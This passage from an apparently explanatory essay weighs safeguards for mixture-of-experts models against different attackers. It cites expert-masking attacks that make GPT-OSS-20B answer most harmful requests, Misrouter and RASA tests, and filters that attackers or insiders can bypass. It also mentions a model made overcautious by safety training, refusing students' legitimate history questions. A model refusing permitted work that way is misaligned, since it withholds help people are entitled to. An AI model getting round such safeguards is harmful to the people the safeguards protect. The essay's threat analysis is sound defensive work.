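The school-software firm might read that masking experts makes GPT-OSS-20B answer 86.3% of harmful requests, and pay for a version trained to withstand masking. That version would add no protection against the firm's students, who can't mask experts anyway, or against the host's engineer, who can load the original model instead.

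The training might help against the students' prompts, as extra safety training did in Fei and colleagues' tests of Misrouter. If so, the firm should choose it for its results on prompts and weigh those results against its drawbacks. If the helper became as overcautious as Qwen3 did under RASA, it would refuse many more questions from students asking about poisons in a history lesson.

The opposite mistake is to trust a safeguard that the attacker controls. A developer might release an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a recommended filter and a list of experts to disable, then report a low attack success rate with both in place. Honest hosts and their customers would benefit, but someone who wants harmful answers would download the weights and ignore the filter and the list. For that person, the relevant figure is the success rate after fine-tuning, without either safeguard.

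A host makes the same mistake when it names its output filter as the safeguard against insiders but lets the engineer who runs the model maintain the filter too. Handing the filter to another team, or to the school-software firm, would take little effort and would make the same program constrain that engineer as well.
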